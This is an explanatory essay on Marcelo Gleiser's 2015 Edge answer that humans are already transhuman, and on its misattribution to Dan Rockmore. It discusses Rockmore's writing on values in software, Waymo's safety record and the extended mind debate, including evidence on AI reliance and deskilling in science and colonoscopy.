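# Dan Rockmore, Marcelo Gleiser and the 2015 Edge essay on humans as cyborgs

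## What Edge asked in 2015 and who wrote the cyborg essay

In January 2015 the website Edge published 186 short answers to the question "What do you think about machines that think?" In one of them, "Welcome To Your Transhuman Self", the Dartmouth College physicist Marcelo Gleiser wrote that people have already merged with their machines. On this view humans are, loosely speaking, already cyborgs (beings part organism and part machine), and the fear that separate thinking machines will displace them may start from a false premise. Dan Rockmore, a mathematician at Dartmouth, did not write the essay or answer the 2015 question.

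### Edge and its annual question

John Brockman, a literary agent for many popular science authors, ran Edge as an online salon. Each January he put one question to its members and published their answers together. He had done so since 1998, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Edge Question 02015* (2015) (the foundation writes years with five digits), and he usually got more than a hundred essays. He asked "What is your dangerous idea?" in 2006 and "What will change everything?" in 2009. The biologist Jerry Coyne wrote in *2017 Edge Question* (2017), on his blog Why Evolution Is True, that Brockman asks "his stable of writers" for brief answers, posts them online and later turns them into a book.

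By 16 January 2015 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in Munich had begun to run a selection of the answers, and within the year they appeared in Brockman's 576-page book *What to Think About Machines That Think* (2015). On the web page that introduces the question, Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Brockman gives the length of the whole manuscript as 131,500 words. The average answer is therefore about 700 words long, while Gleiser's is only about 400. The internet researcher Sheizaf Rafaeli, another contributor, wrote in a newspaper column at the time that Edge had asked for short answers. An essay as short as Gleiser's has room for a claim and some examples, but little for definitions or replies to objections.

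The contributors were invited, and ranged from the founders of the AI company DeepMind to the musician Brian Eno. Rafaeli noted that many of them were close friends of Brockman, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik disclosed in her own column that Brockman was her agent. The number of contributors who leaned one way or the other is therefore poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believed in 2015. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, introducing his own answer on his website, recalled that the contributors had not seen the other responses before submitting (Omohundro 2015, *Edge Essay*), so those who had the same idea did not copy it from each other's answers.

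### How Brockman framed the question

Brockman began by writing that philosophical discussion of AI in the 1980s had been about whether computers can "really" think, refer to things or be conscious. By 2015, he wrote, this had given way to discussion of how people should deal with forms of AI that many argued already existed.

Brockman then took the word "superintelligence" from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it as the title of his 2014 book. It means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. Brockman wrote that AIs that reached this level could pose "existential risks", or dangers to the survival of humanity. He tied these risks to *Our Final Hour*, a book by the astronomer Martin Rees on how civilization might destroy itself. He also cited the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell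 the end of the human race". Bostrom and Rees both sent in answers, but Hawking did not.

In all of this, the AI is separate from the people it endangers, and Gleiser disputes that separation. Since he had not seen the other answers, he was disputing the public debate that Brockman was summarizing, not anything Bostrom or Rees wrote for the collection.

The rest of Brockman's introduction is less gloomy and much stranger. He asks whether people should also consider what AIs might be thinking about, whether AIs would want civil rights, and whether they have feelings. He also asks what kind of government an AI would choose for humans and what kind of society it would choose for itself. Most of these questions separate "us" from "them" as firmly as Hawking's warning does, but Brockman also asks whether "their" society might be "our" society. A contributor who thought the line between people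 and machines had already disappeared could start from that question.

Brockman also asked for no more science fiction, and he proposed giving Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, a well-deserved rest. AI had been a topic in his circle since 1980, when he discussed it with the writers Pamela McCorduck and Isaac Asimov, and he felt that some of the material had become stale. His list of fiction to set aside includes *2001*, *Her*, *The Matrix* and the Borg, the collective of half-mechanical beings in *Star Trek* who are the best-known cyborgs in popular culture. Gleiser opens with a much more ordinary example, a commuter who has left a phone at home.

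### The evidence on authorship

Edge gave each answer its own page. The page for this one has Gleiser's picture and lists his Dartmouth chair and his book *The Island of Knowledge*, above the full text of the essay that Gleiser (2015) published as *Welcome To Your Transhuman Self*. These details would normally be enough to show that he wrote it.

Brockman's list of the 186 responses also includes Gleiser, between the anthropologist Nina Jablonski and the psychologist Gary Klein, but not Rockmore. A separate Edge page has a picture and a one-line description of every contributor that year. It includes three Daniels (the philosopher Dennett, the linguist Everett and the computer designer Hillis) but no Rockmore, and only Gleiser's entry mentions Dartmouth.

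An editor can add or drop essays between the website and the printed book, but Rockmore has no essay in Brockman's volume either. Gleiser's essay is the eighteenth of 186 in the table of contents, after McCorduck's and before one by the physicist Sean Carroll.

Two other contributors attributed the essay to Gleiser in 2015. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo did so in January, within days of publication, on 13.7, a science blog of the American broadcaster NPR. New Hampshire Public Radio still carries her column, *Is There Something Uncanny About Machines That Can Think?* Lombrozo listed herself, Gleiser and the biologist Stuart Kauffman as the three writers from the blog who contributed that year. She summarized Gleiser as suggesting that "we're already living as transhumans", enhanced by gadgets and by medicine. Her column is useful evidence because it credits Gleiser, her colleague on the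 blog, with the essay's argument as well as naming him as a contributor.

In October 2015 the writer Maria Popova reviewed the book on her site, The Marginalian, in *What to Think About Machines That Think*, and quoted a long passage under Gleiser's name. Her text differs from the online version only by the kind of small changes a copy editor would make. For example, an athlete's carbon-fiber legs carry their owner forward "with competitive ease" online and "with ease" in Popova's quotation.

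Rockmore wrote for Edge in 2017, not 2015, answering that year's question about scientific ideas that deserve to be better known. *The Trolley Problem* (Rockmore, 2017) discusses the values that engineers build into machines such as driverless cars, and does not contain the word "cyborg". He also wrote about AI in 2015, but for the *Huffington Post*, which published *Our Mother the Machine* (Rockmore, 2015) in May, four months after the Edge answers came out. It opens with two recent films, *Her* and *The Imitation Game*, and with Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

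### The two Dartmouth professors

Daniel Rockmore, who signs his popular articles as Dan, took his doctorate at Harvard in 1989. At Dartmouth he has been professor of mathematics and computer science and director of the Neukom Institute for Computational Science. The Neukom Institute's *Daniel Rockmore* lists his fields as complex systems, machine learning and applied harmonic analysis (the mathematics of breaking signals into simple waves). He also writes for general readers in publications including *The New Yorker*, *Slate* and *The Atlantic*. Salon's *Daniel Rockmore* lists four documentaries on mathematics and computer science that he helped to produce.

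Marcelo Gleiser is a theoretical physicist and cosmologist from Brazil, where his books are bestsellers. He has been professor of physics and astronomy and Appleton Professor of Natural Philosophy at Dartmouth, and in 2019 he won the Templeton Prize, worth 1.1 million pounds (Dartmouth, *Marcelo Gleiser Wins the 2019 Templeton Prize*, 2019). The Templeton Prize's announcement (2019) described him as a leading proponent of the view that science, philosophy and spirituality complement one another.

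### Cyborg, transhuman and superintelligence

Gleiser uses the word "cyborg" only once, where he writes that others like to speculate about when humans will hybridize with machines and become "a cyborg with a beating heart". He himself claims that "we are already transhuman". Calling his text the cyborg essay is therefore a convenience that relies on a fairly loose meaning of "cyborg".

"Cyborg" is short for "cybernetic organism". Punya Mishra, in an essay on teaching online, defines it as "a hybrid of machine and organism", then follows the theorist Donna Haraway in saying more broadly that everyone is now a cyborg. His examples are pacemakers and contact lenses. Strictly, a cyborg has a device in or on the body that works as part of it, but the sense that matters for Gleiser's argument is looser and covers anyone whose thinking depends on devices, wherever those devices are.

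The two senses apply to different people. Someone with a pacemaker and no phone is a cyborg in the strict sense, though the pacemaker does no thinking. The commuter without a phone is a cyborg only in the other sense, with no machinery in the body but a reliance on the missing phone for the day's memory, directions and conversation. Gleiser lists titanium joints, pacemakers and hearing aids alongside phones, online personas and scientific computers without sorting them. The phones and computers provide most of the support for a claim about the future of intelligence.

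Gleiser calls the present human condition "transhuman". He does not define the word, but his examples suggest it means a human whose abilities and identity technology has extended. On identity, he says of the commuter that "without your cell phone you are no longer you". Elsewhere, the word and related terms usually refer to the future. Gleiser took part in a public conversation at Dartmouth with the neuroscientist Ed Boyden and the journalist Mark O'Connell. In the event notice, the Institute for Cross-Disciplinary Engagement's *Cyborgs, Futurists, & Transhumanism*, the organizers asked whether scientists can turn humans into machine-like creatures that are stronger, smarter and perhaps even immortal. Being transhuman in the sense of the 2015 essay does not require immortality or even unusual strength.

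A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. This definition sets a level of ability but leaves open what kind of thing has it. Brockman applied the word to AIs, while Gleiser imagines that people will "become super intelligent" by extending their brainpower with digital technology, which the definition allows. A pocket calculator doesn't meet the definition, because it beats everyone in only one field, arithmetic. A scientist who uses a computer to solve a problem that was out of reach a few decades ago doesn't meet it either, for much the same reason. Of the two conditions in Gleiser's essay, then, only the transhuman one describes people in 2015, while superintelligence was still a hope.

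## What Rockmore has written about humans and machines

Rockmore's essays on people and machines start from a different view than Gleiser's. In 2015 he wrote about machines that pass for people, and in 2017 about machines that act in people's place. His 2025 essay describes a scientist talking a problem through with a chatbot, an example closer to the idea that a person and a machine can form one thinking system.

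### Machines that pass for people

Rockmore opened "Our Mother the Machine", his May 2015 *Huffington Post* article, by observing that the past couple of years had been great for AI at the movies. *Her*, about a relationship between a person and an operating system, and *The Imitation Game*, about Turing, had both won Oscars for their screenplays. He considered the Turing test, in which the conversation partner stays hidden, central to both films. If a machine passes, he wrote, technology has made a great leap in "the bridging of brains with bits and bytes".

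The Turing test doesn't measure the merger of humans and machines that Gleiser describes, although the word "bridging" suggests it. The test needs two parties who are strangers to each other, and a machine passes if it can stand in for a person. It has no category for a person who answers with the help of a phone, which is roughly how Gleiser sees people in 2015.

Rockmore kept this framing in a later *New Yorker* article on machines that write poetry, which Dartmouth Computer Science excerpted. He called the history of intelligent machines "one of moving goalposts". Once a machine can do one thing, people ask whether it can do another, often something they connect with emotion. A robot that cleans crumbs off the living room floor impresses and scares them less than one that gives them a lump in the throat. He thought poetry was a good next goal because its roots are in the inspirational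 and the comical. Each time people move the goalposts, they redraw the line between themselves and machines, a line Gleiser thinks has already disappeared.

### How values get into software

In "The Trolley Problem", his 2017 Edge answer, Rockmore moved from machines' ability to imitate to their role in making decisions. He begins by observing that people increasingly hand decisions to machines and the software that runs them. A program that makes decisions needs some ranking of outcomes, because deciding means preferring one outcome to another. Rockmore calls this ranking a "utility function", a term from economics for a rule that gives each outcome a number according to its worth. Developers have to supply the ranking, and in doing so they write values into the machine.

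His first examples are harmless. A shopping site recommends one blender over another because past data suggest that the customer is more likely to buy it. With shoes, the site may do better to show an expensive pair that the customer probably won't buy. In an invented example, a 3% chance of selling $300 shoes is worth $9 on average, while a 10% chance of selling $60 shoes is worth $6. A program that maximizes expected revenue therefore shows the $300 pair, whether or not it suits the customer.

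More is at stake when this kind of software, known as a recommender system, selects news or information. Rockmore warned that the values in the program "may start shaping your values", and through them those of society. This part of the essay best fits the idea of a single system, because a reader's past choices influence what the program selects, and those selections may change what the reader cares about and so chooses next.

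The values in the program come from its developers, and the reader may not share them. Gleiser's commuter feels incomplete without the phone, but Rockmore's argument gives the commuter a reason to be uneasy about using it, because a device that people depend on to think may also steer their thinking for someone else's benefit. Rockmore raises this only as a possibility and offers no evidence of how often it happens.

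His claim that decision making "always" comes with a utility function is too strong if he means it literally. A program that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A still makes choices, but no set of numbers can represent that ranking. A car that obeys a fixed rule, such as never crossing a solid line, doesn't need to calculate what anything is worth. A weaker form of his conclusion about engineers still holds, since whoever chose the rule favored some outcomes over others.

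### The trolley problem and its critics

Rockmore used the trolley problem, which gave his essay its title, to discuss decisions about life and death. A trolley that cannot brake is heading for five people, and someone can throw a switch to divert it to a track with only one person on it. In Rockmore's variations, the one might be a child and the five elderly, or the one might be a parent and the others single. Anyone whose answer changes with these details has learned something about what they value.

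He then applied the problem to a driverless vehicle that is about to crash. A teenager is on a bike in the breakdown lane, and a stopped car ahead holds the chief executive of a Fortune 500 company and an assistant. "What does your algorithm do and why?" he asked. A human driver would react in an instant, and few people would call that reaction a policy. But engineers write or train the software months earlier, so it is fair to ask them to justify what it does.

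Rockmore's car is a separate thinking machine, an AI system that pursues a task on its own, and the passenger has no part in what it does. Under the extended mind thesis, an outside tool can be part of a person's mind if it plays the right role in their thinking. Even that thesis would hardly apply to a car that swerves while its passenger is reading.

Philosophers and psychologists had been arguing about trolleys for decades by then. The philosopher Philippa Foot devised the problem in the 1960s, according to Nautilus' *It's Time to Retire the "Trolley Problem"* (2016), and Judith Jarvis Thomson did most to popularize it. In a version Thomson published in 1976, the only way to save five people is to push a very large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley but recoil from pushing the man, even though one person dies instead of five in both cases.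 This makes it hard to write common morality into a car as a simple utility function, because a function that counts only deaths treats the two cases the same.

A more basic objection is that trolley cases are a poor guide to moral life. The social psychologist Christopher Bauman and colleagues argued in 2014 that the dilemmas are amusing rather than sobering, do not resemble the moral situations people face, and set off different psychological processes. In a 2009 paper that Nautilus cites, about 5% of the subjects in one study and 12% in another said they could not take the description seriously.

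The certainty of the outcomes is another difficulty. In 2014 the psychologists Katherine Kortenkamp and Colleen Moore gave people one version of the problem with guaranteed outcomes and another with uncertain ones. People were less likely to call killing one to save five moral or appropriate when the outcomes were uncertain. The researchers suggested that people fall back on rules when they cannot be sure of the consequences.

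These studies are about human judgment, not vehicles, but the objection easily applies to cars too. A moving car's software can only estimate whether the brakes will stop it in time or whether a swerve will kill anyone, and slowing down earlier will often prevent the dilemma. Rockmore allowed for probabilities when he discussed shoes but not when he discussed the crash. If engineers polled the public on trolley cases with guaranteed outcomes and programmed the majority's answer into a car, Kortenkamp and Moore's result suggests that the car would sacrifice someone more readily than people would want on a real road. Rockmore did not propose such a poll, though. He used the trolley to show that the code contains values, and an unrealistic example is enough to show that.

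### Waymo's record in 2026

Rockmore ended with a forecast: "We will build driverless cars and they will come with a moral compass". He added that he meant this literally. The first half has come true. Sataua (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, gives more than half a million rides a week.

Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller gap, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Over the roughly 50 million miles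 in the study, that is about 64 crashes, compared with about 200 for human drivers. The gap was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

Waymo has done worse on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Separately, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. The company pointed out that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

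The cars had made similar mistakes before. In June Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Jonathan Groveman, a department spokesperson, told KQED that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions dating from May (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Later in November Waymo issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The reasons were the closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped when police signaled by hand, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

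In these incidents, the cars failed at things expected of a learner driver, such as keeping out of a closed lane and waiting for a police officer. None of them had to choose between victims. Values may still have played a part, though a less dramatic one than in Rockmore's example. The car that tried to pass the patrol cars may have failed to recognize what they were doing, in which case a better moral compass would not have helped. Or it may have classified the scene correctly but given too little weight to waiting. That would be the kind of fault Rockmore had in mind, a bad trade between time and risk that somebody built into the software.

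State officials, along with engineers, are now helping to set the level of risk that a driverless car may impose on a road crew, because the department will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that matching human drivers is only a starting point and that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. He also warned against reading too much into the crash figures, because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, and older versions drove many of the miles.

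Reimer objects even to the word "autonomous". He describes Waymo's service as highly automated, with many "human components behind the scenes", and remote staff can step in when a car has a problem. A robotaxi is therefore less separate from people than the car in Rockmore's example, and one could call the car and its support staff a single system. But the staff work for Waymo and the passenger is only being carried, so this arrangement gives little support to Gleiser, who was writing about people whose own abilities grow.

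### Brainstorming with ChatGPT

In August 2025, *The New Yorker* published Rockmore's essay "What It's Like to Brainstorm with a Bot". It describes how the neuroscientist Luke Chang worked through a modeling problem with ChatGPT during a drive.

Chang's case is closer to Gleiser's picture than the robotaxi is. Waymo's software takes over a task and frees the passenger to think about something else, whereas the chatbot contributed to Chang's thinking as it happened. Each reply in such an exchange depends on what the person has just said, and the person's next idea may depend on the reply, so it can be hard to say afterwards who contributed what.

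But the same is true of a good conversation with a colleague, and people don't think of the two colleagues as having merged. One drive is also much weaker evidence of dependence than Gleiser's commuter relying on a phone every day. It can't show whether Chang would have got as far alone, or on the phone with another neuroscientist.

Rockmore's 2017 argument also applies to chatbots. The company that trains a chatbot decides which kinds of answer to reward, much as a shop decides what its recommendations should maximize. A scientist who regularly consults a chatbot may come to favor the lines of research it tends to suggest, without noticing that the preference began with the company's choices.

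## The argument that humans have already merged with their machines

Rockmore's last example was one scientist talking to one chatbot on one drive. Gleiser makes a much larger claim, about everyone's daily life. As a series of steps, it goes like this:

1. A commuter who has left a phone at home feels loss and disconnection, and is in some sense no longer the same person.
2. The phone is one case among many. Online personas extend the self, implants and carbon-fiber legs extend the body, and computers extend what a scientist's brain can do.
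3. People are therefore "already transhuman".
4. If so, the future of intelligence may lie inside the human brain, in people whom technology has made far more intelligent, rather than outside it.
5. The fear that electronic brains will surpass people and make them superfluous may then rest on a wrong premise.

Gleiser states the first three steps but poses the last two as questions. After describing the fear, he asks, "What if this premise is fundamentally wrong?" A few lines later he asserts that the future of AI "is about expanding our abilities into new realms". He does not call people cyborgs, although other writers had done so for years on much the same grounds.

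### From astronauts to stone tools

The word "cyborg" comes from space medicine. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) asked how people could live away from Earth. They compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that takes a little water ashore. A clever enough fish would instead build a device that let it breathe air, and they wanted to alter the astronaut in a similar way. In one design, a sensor reads the astronaut's blood pressure and compares it with a target, and the difference controls the release of a drug. Part of the hardware already existed. A photograph in the article shows a 220-gram rat with a small drug pump under its skin.

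They proposed the name "Cyborg" for a body with such devices built in, and they insisted that the devices work unconsciously. An astronaut who had to keep making adjustments just to stay alive would be "a slave to the machine". The devices would handle routine bodily functions and leave the person free to think. A pacemaker fits this description well, but a phone is almost the reverse, since it stays outside the body, takes up attention all day and takes over some of the thinking.

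Ordinary usage is stricter still. In *Are you a Cyborg?*, Ivan Kelly (2020) suspects that most people would not call someone with a pacemaker a cyborg, and he excludes an uncle with false teeth and metal hips. The titanium joints in step 2 therefore give the argument little support. Kelly discusses the looser sense of the word separately and mentions that Elon Musk uses it.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses "cyborg" most broadly. In The Technium's *We, the Domesticated Cyborg*, he argues that humans began as cyborgs when their ancestors chipped stone scrapers 2.5 million years ago. Cooking then served as an external stomach, which allowed people to evolve smaller teeth and jaw muscles. If this is the right sense, step 3 is true but familiar, and we learn nothing about AI from it. To establish more, Gleiser needs a reason to count some tools as part of a person and others as merely useful.

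### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers had offered such a reason in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They listed their names in order of how strongly they believed its thesis, with Clark first. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, where players must judge whether a falling shape will fit a slot. Rotating the shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button, and players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits.

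Suppose a future player has a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work would clearly count as thinking. The button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it lies outside the skull. Whether that difference matters is the point in dispute, so nobody can assume that it does. The resulting rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking outside it.

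The paper's best-known case extends the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in the notebook and goes to 53rd Street too. People say Inga believed the museum was there even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that people should also say Otto believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

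They named four features that make the case convincing:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They were unsure whether the fourth is necessary, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. Their conclusion about identity is the closest precedent for Gleiser's commuter. They wrote that Otto himself is best regarded as an organism coupled with outside resources, and that interfering with his surroundings might in some cases be as serious as interfering with his person.

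Clark soon put the thesis in terms of cyborgs in *Natural Born Cyborgs* (2001), which appeared on Edge, the website that published Gleiser 14 years later. He wrote that he had no implants, pacemaker or even glasses, yet was "slowly becoming more and more a Cyborg". He explained that brains are good at completing patterns but bad at long chains of logic. Someone who multiplies 667 by 999 on paper turns one hard problem into a series of easy ones, such as 9 times 7, and writes down the intermediate results.

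Clark agreed with Kevin Kelly that merging with technology is ancient, and dated it back to speech. He thought the new development was technology that continually tailors itself to its user, at which point the line between tool and user "becomes flimsy indeed". Recommender systems tailor themselves in this way, which worried Rockmore, whereas Clark took it as a sign of merger.

### Does a phone pass the test? Does a chatbot?

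The sense of loss in step 1 is not one of the four features. People also feel lost without their house keys, but no one considers the keys part of the mind. Whether a phone is part of the mind depends on its role in its owner's thinking, which differs from one part of the phone to another.

A phone's calendar and address book do very well on this test. The owner consults them all the time, gets an answer in seconds, believes it without checking and usually typed it in. Forgetting the phone for a day doesn't change this, because Clark and Chalmers allow for occasional disconnections, and Otto can't read his notebook in the shower either. The Internet does worse. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected it to fail on several counts, except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Heavy reliance has since become normal, but a sensible person still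 doesn't believe every search result and has never seen most of them before, so by this test most of what a phone provides is outside its owner's mind.

A chatbot is harder to classify. It is easy to reach and many people use it constantly, so it can have the first two features. It usually lacks the fourth, because people ask it for things they don't already know. There is now some evidence on the third, automatic acceptance. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. On average, the scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise.

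Otto doesn't question what he reads in his notebook. The other two-thirds of requests are ambiguous, since a scientist who asks nothing further may have accepted the answer, checked it elsewhere or discarded it. Still, these users seem to treat ChatGPT more like a colleague than like their own memory, at least where mistakes are likely. They are right to. Acceptance without checking is therefore an odd criterion for merging with a machine, because it implies that a careless user has merged with the chatbot more fully than a careful one.

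Brainstorming with a chatbot may still count as thinking, because the four features are conditions for an outside *belief*. The Tetris button is part of a *process*, which nobody has to endorse, and the chatbot may be too. Clark and Chalmers gave a group of people brainstorming around a table as an example of how language extends thought, and they allowed that one person could hold another's beliefs. They cited the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name and relied on his wife Nell to recognize people for him. According to *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI's own summary of the ChatGPT study, 68% of the scientists used the chatbot to develop research ideas. If a spouse can qualify, it is hard to see why a chatbot that helps to form an idea never could.

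Clark expects some AI to qualify. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, he said that outside information counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows, and that people will get used to this as they adopt "more personalized A.I." An assistant that kept years of its user's notes would be much closer to Otto's notebook than a chatbot with no information about its user. Others think that generative AI needs its own category. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins the word "midtended", between "intended" and "extended", and develops the idea through examples from drawing and writing. It also discusses risks such as creative atrophy and alienation, which would be strange risks if the AI were part of the user's own mind.

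### Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with this question and give the answer they think Clark is committed to: "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They object that Clark moves from the claim that a person is coupled to a thing, in the sense of relying on it, trusting it and keeping it at hand, to the claim that the thing is part of the person's thinking. The second claim does not follow from the first. Nerves, for example, connect to muscles and make them contract, but they are not part of the muscles.

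Adams and Aizawa argue that whether something is part of thinking depends on the kind of process that goes on in it. They propose that thinking involves "non-derived content", or meaning that does not depend on convention. The ink in Otto's notebook refers to 53rd Street only because English speakers use those marks that way, whereas a thought about a tree does not get its meaning from any such agreement. They conclude that, on current evidence, thinking happens only in brains, though they accept that future evidence could change this.

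Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that much of the quarrel was the two sides talking past each other. He denied that the objection undermines the extended mind, and argued that his critics' own theory rules it out only by adding implausible claims. He had also suggested that a notebook and a biological memory may have enough in common, as systems that store, transform and retrieve information, for one science to cover both. Adams and Aizawa answered that the mere possibility of this is not evidence for it.

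The pencil example is a weaker objection than it seems. No single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, yet neurons are certainly part of the system that does. Clark and Chalmers also relied on the role that the information plays, not on coupling alone, and Otto can't look up an address in a rock, however much he trusts it. But the objection does work against Gleiser, who bases a claim about who the commuter is on the commuter's reliance on the phone. He doesn't say what role the phone plays, so he has no answer to the example of the nerve and the muscle.

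Part of the case against Clark is out of date. Adams and Aizawa pointed out that brains could process language and recognize faces in varied conditions while cell phones and other consumer electronics could not, but phones now do both. Their deeper point was about how the processing works, and a phone may well recognize a face by a different method. Progress in AI also creates a difficulty for Clark. A notebook is a good candidate for part of Otto's mind because it can do nothing without him. The more thinking a chatbot can do alone, the more natural it is to describe it as a second thinker rather than as part of the user's mind.

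### What happens when the tool is gone

Gleiser also made a testable claim when he called the pace of scientific progress "a direct correlate of our alliance with digital machines". That alliance has grown. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and Britain and examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. Nearly half of the scientists used some form of AI daily, and on average they reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which went into more research. These are the scientists' own estimates, and the research team includes many Google employees.

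Faster work did not lead directly to faster science. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need to verify what the AI produced. THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) notes that this checking takes up some of the time saved. AI seems to have sped up the early stages of research more than the later ones, so the correlation Gleiser had in mind is weaker than he suggested.

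Time saved is also a poor measure of dependence. A dishwasher saves hours, but its owner can still wash dishes by hand. Clark and Chalmers suggest a better test: whether removing the outside component lowers the person's competence, as losing part of the brain would. Performance may fall back to its level before the tool arrived, or it may fall lower because the person has since lost some skill.

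Colonoscopy is a rare case in which both can be measured. AI systems can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a type that can become cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without.

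Zhou's main subject is a Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, who looked only at examinations done without AI. Four centers introduced the software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The study's 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years' experience on average. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and he speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

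The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the before and after groups, so the groups may have differed in ways the analysis missed. The later group had more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, so the rate should have gone up, which if anything makes the result more striking. But Zhou points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

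A larger trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

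| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. However, the less experienced doctors had about 17 months' more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and a few of them did very few examinations in that phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, and that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on such loss of skill only in the Polish study, and described it as an early signal.

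The results for the experienced Norwegian doctors make it harder to argue that people have merged with a technology just because they use it. These doctors did more than a thousand examinations with the software, found no more polyps with it than before, and did no worse once it was removed. The less experienced doctors did benefit from it, which is at least the kind of effect an extended mind should have. If the Polish result holds up, doctors may find more polyps with the software but become worse at finding them without it. Gleiser hoped that people would use technology "to grow as a species", but he did not consider that it might weaken their own abilities.

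Clark told New Scientist that "offloading begets offloading", meaning that people who hand over some mental work may hand over more. He doesn't think extending the mind is good or bad in itself, but he worries that relying on generative AI and other online services leaves people vulnerable if those services fail. An outage at a large AI company would affect many users at once, unlike Gleiser's forgotten phone, which affects one commuter for a day.

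Gleiser's "we" may be fair for phones, but with AI it so far describes a minority of workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026 and found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly for their jobs. The 9% who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the time saved.

### From the pocket to the brain

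Step 4 does not follow from step 3. The argument relies on phones and scientific computers, which are outside the head, but Gleiser then asks whether the future of intelligence is "not outside but inside the human brain". The pacemakers and hearing aids in his list are inside or on the body, but they restore a heartbeat or hearing and don't make anyone more intelligent.

The extended mind thesis can't close this gap, because it holds that the boundary of the skull doesn't matter. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the future of intelligence could be outside the brain and still be human, but if they are wrong, the phone was never part of the commuter's mind and step 3 loses its best support. On a kinder reading, Gleiser may mean "inside" as "part of human thinking", wherever the hardware is. The essay then makes sense, but step 4 becomes a forecast that people will keep absorbing their tools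 as the tools become more capable, and the example of a forgotten phone can't establish that.

*Instrumental succession* (2026) also calls the merger "a present reality", but for a different reason, which is that language models are built from human thought and reason in human concepts. This claim is about what the machines are made of, so it would hold even if nobody depended on them. But a child is also made from its parents and learns to think in their language, and still grows up to be a separate person.

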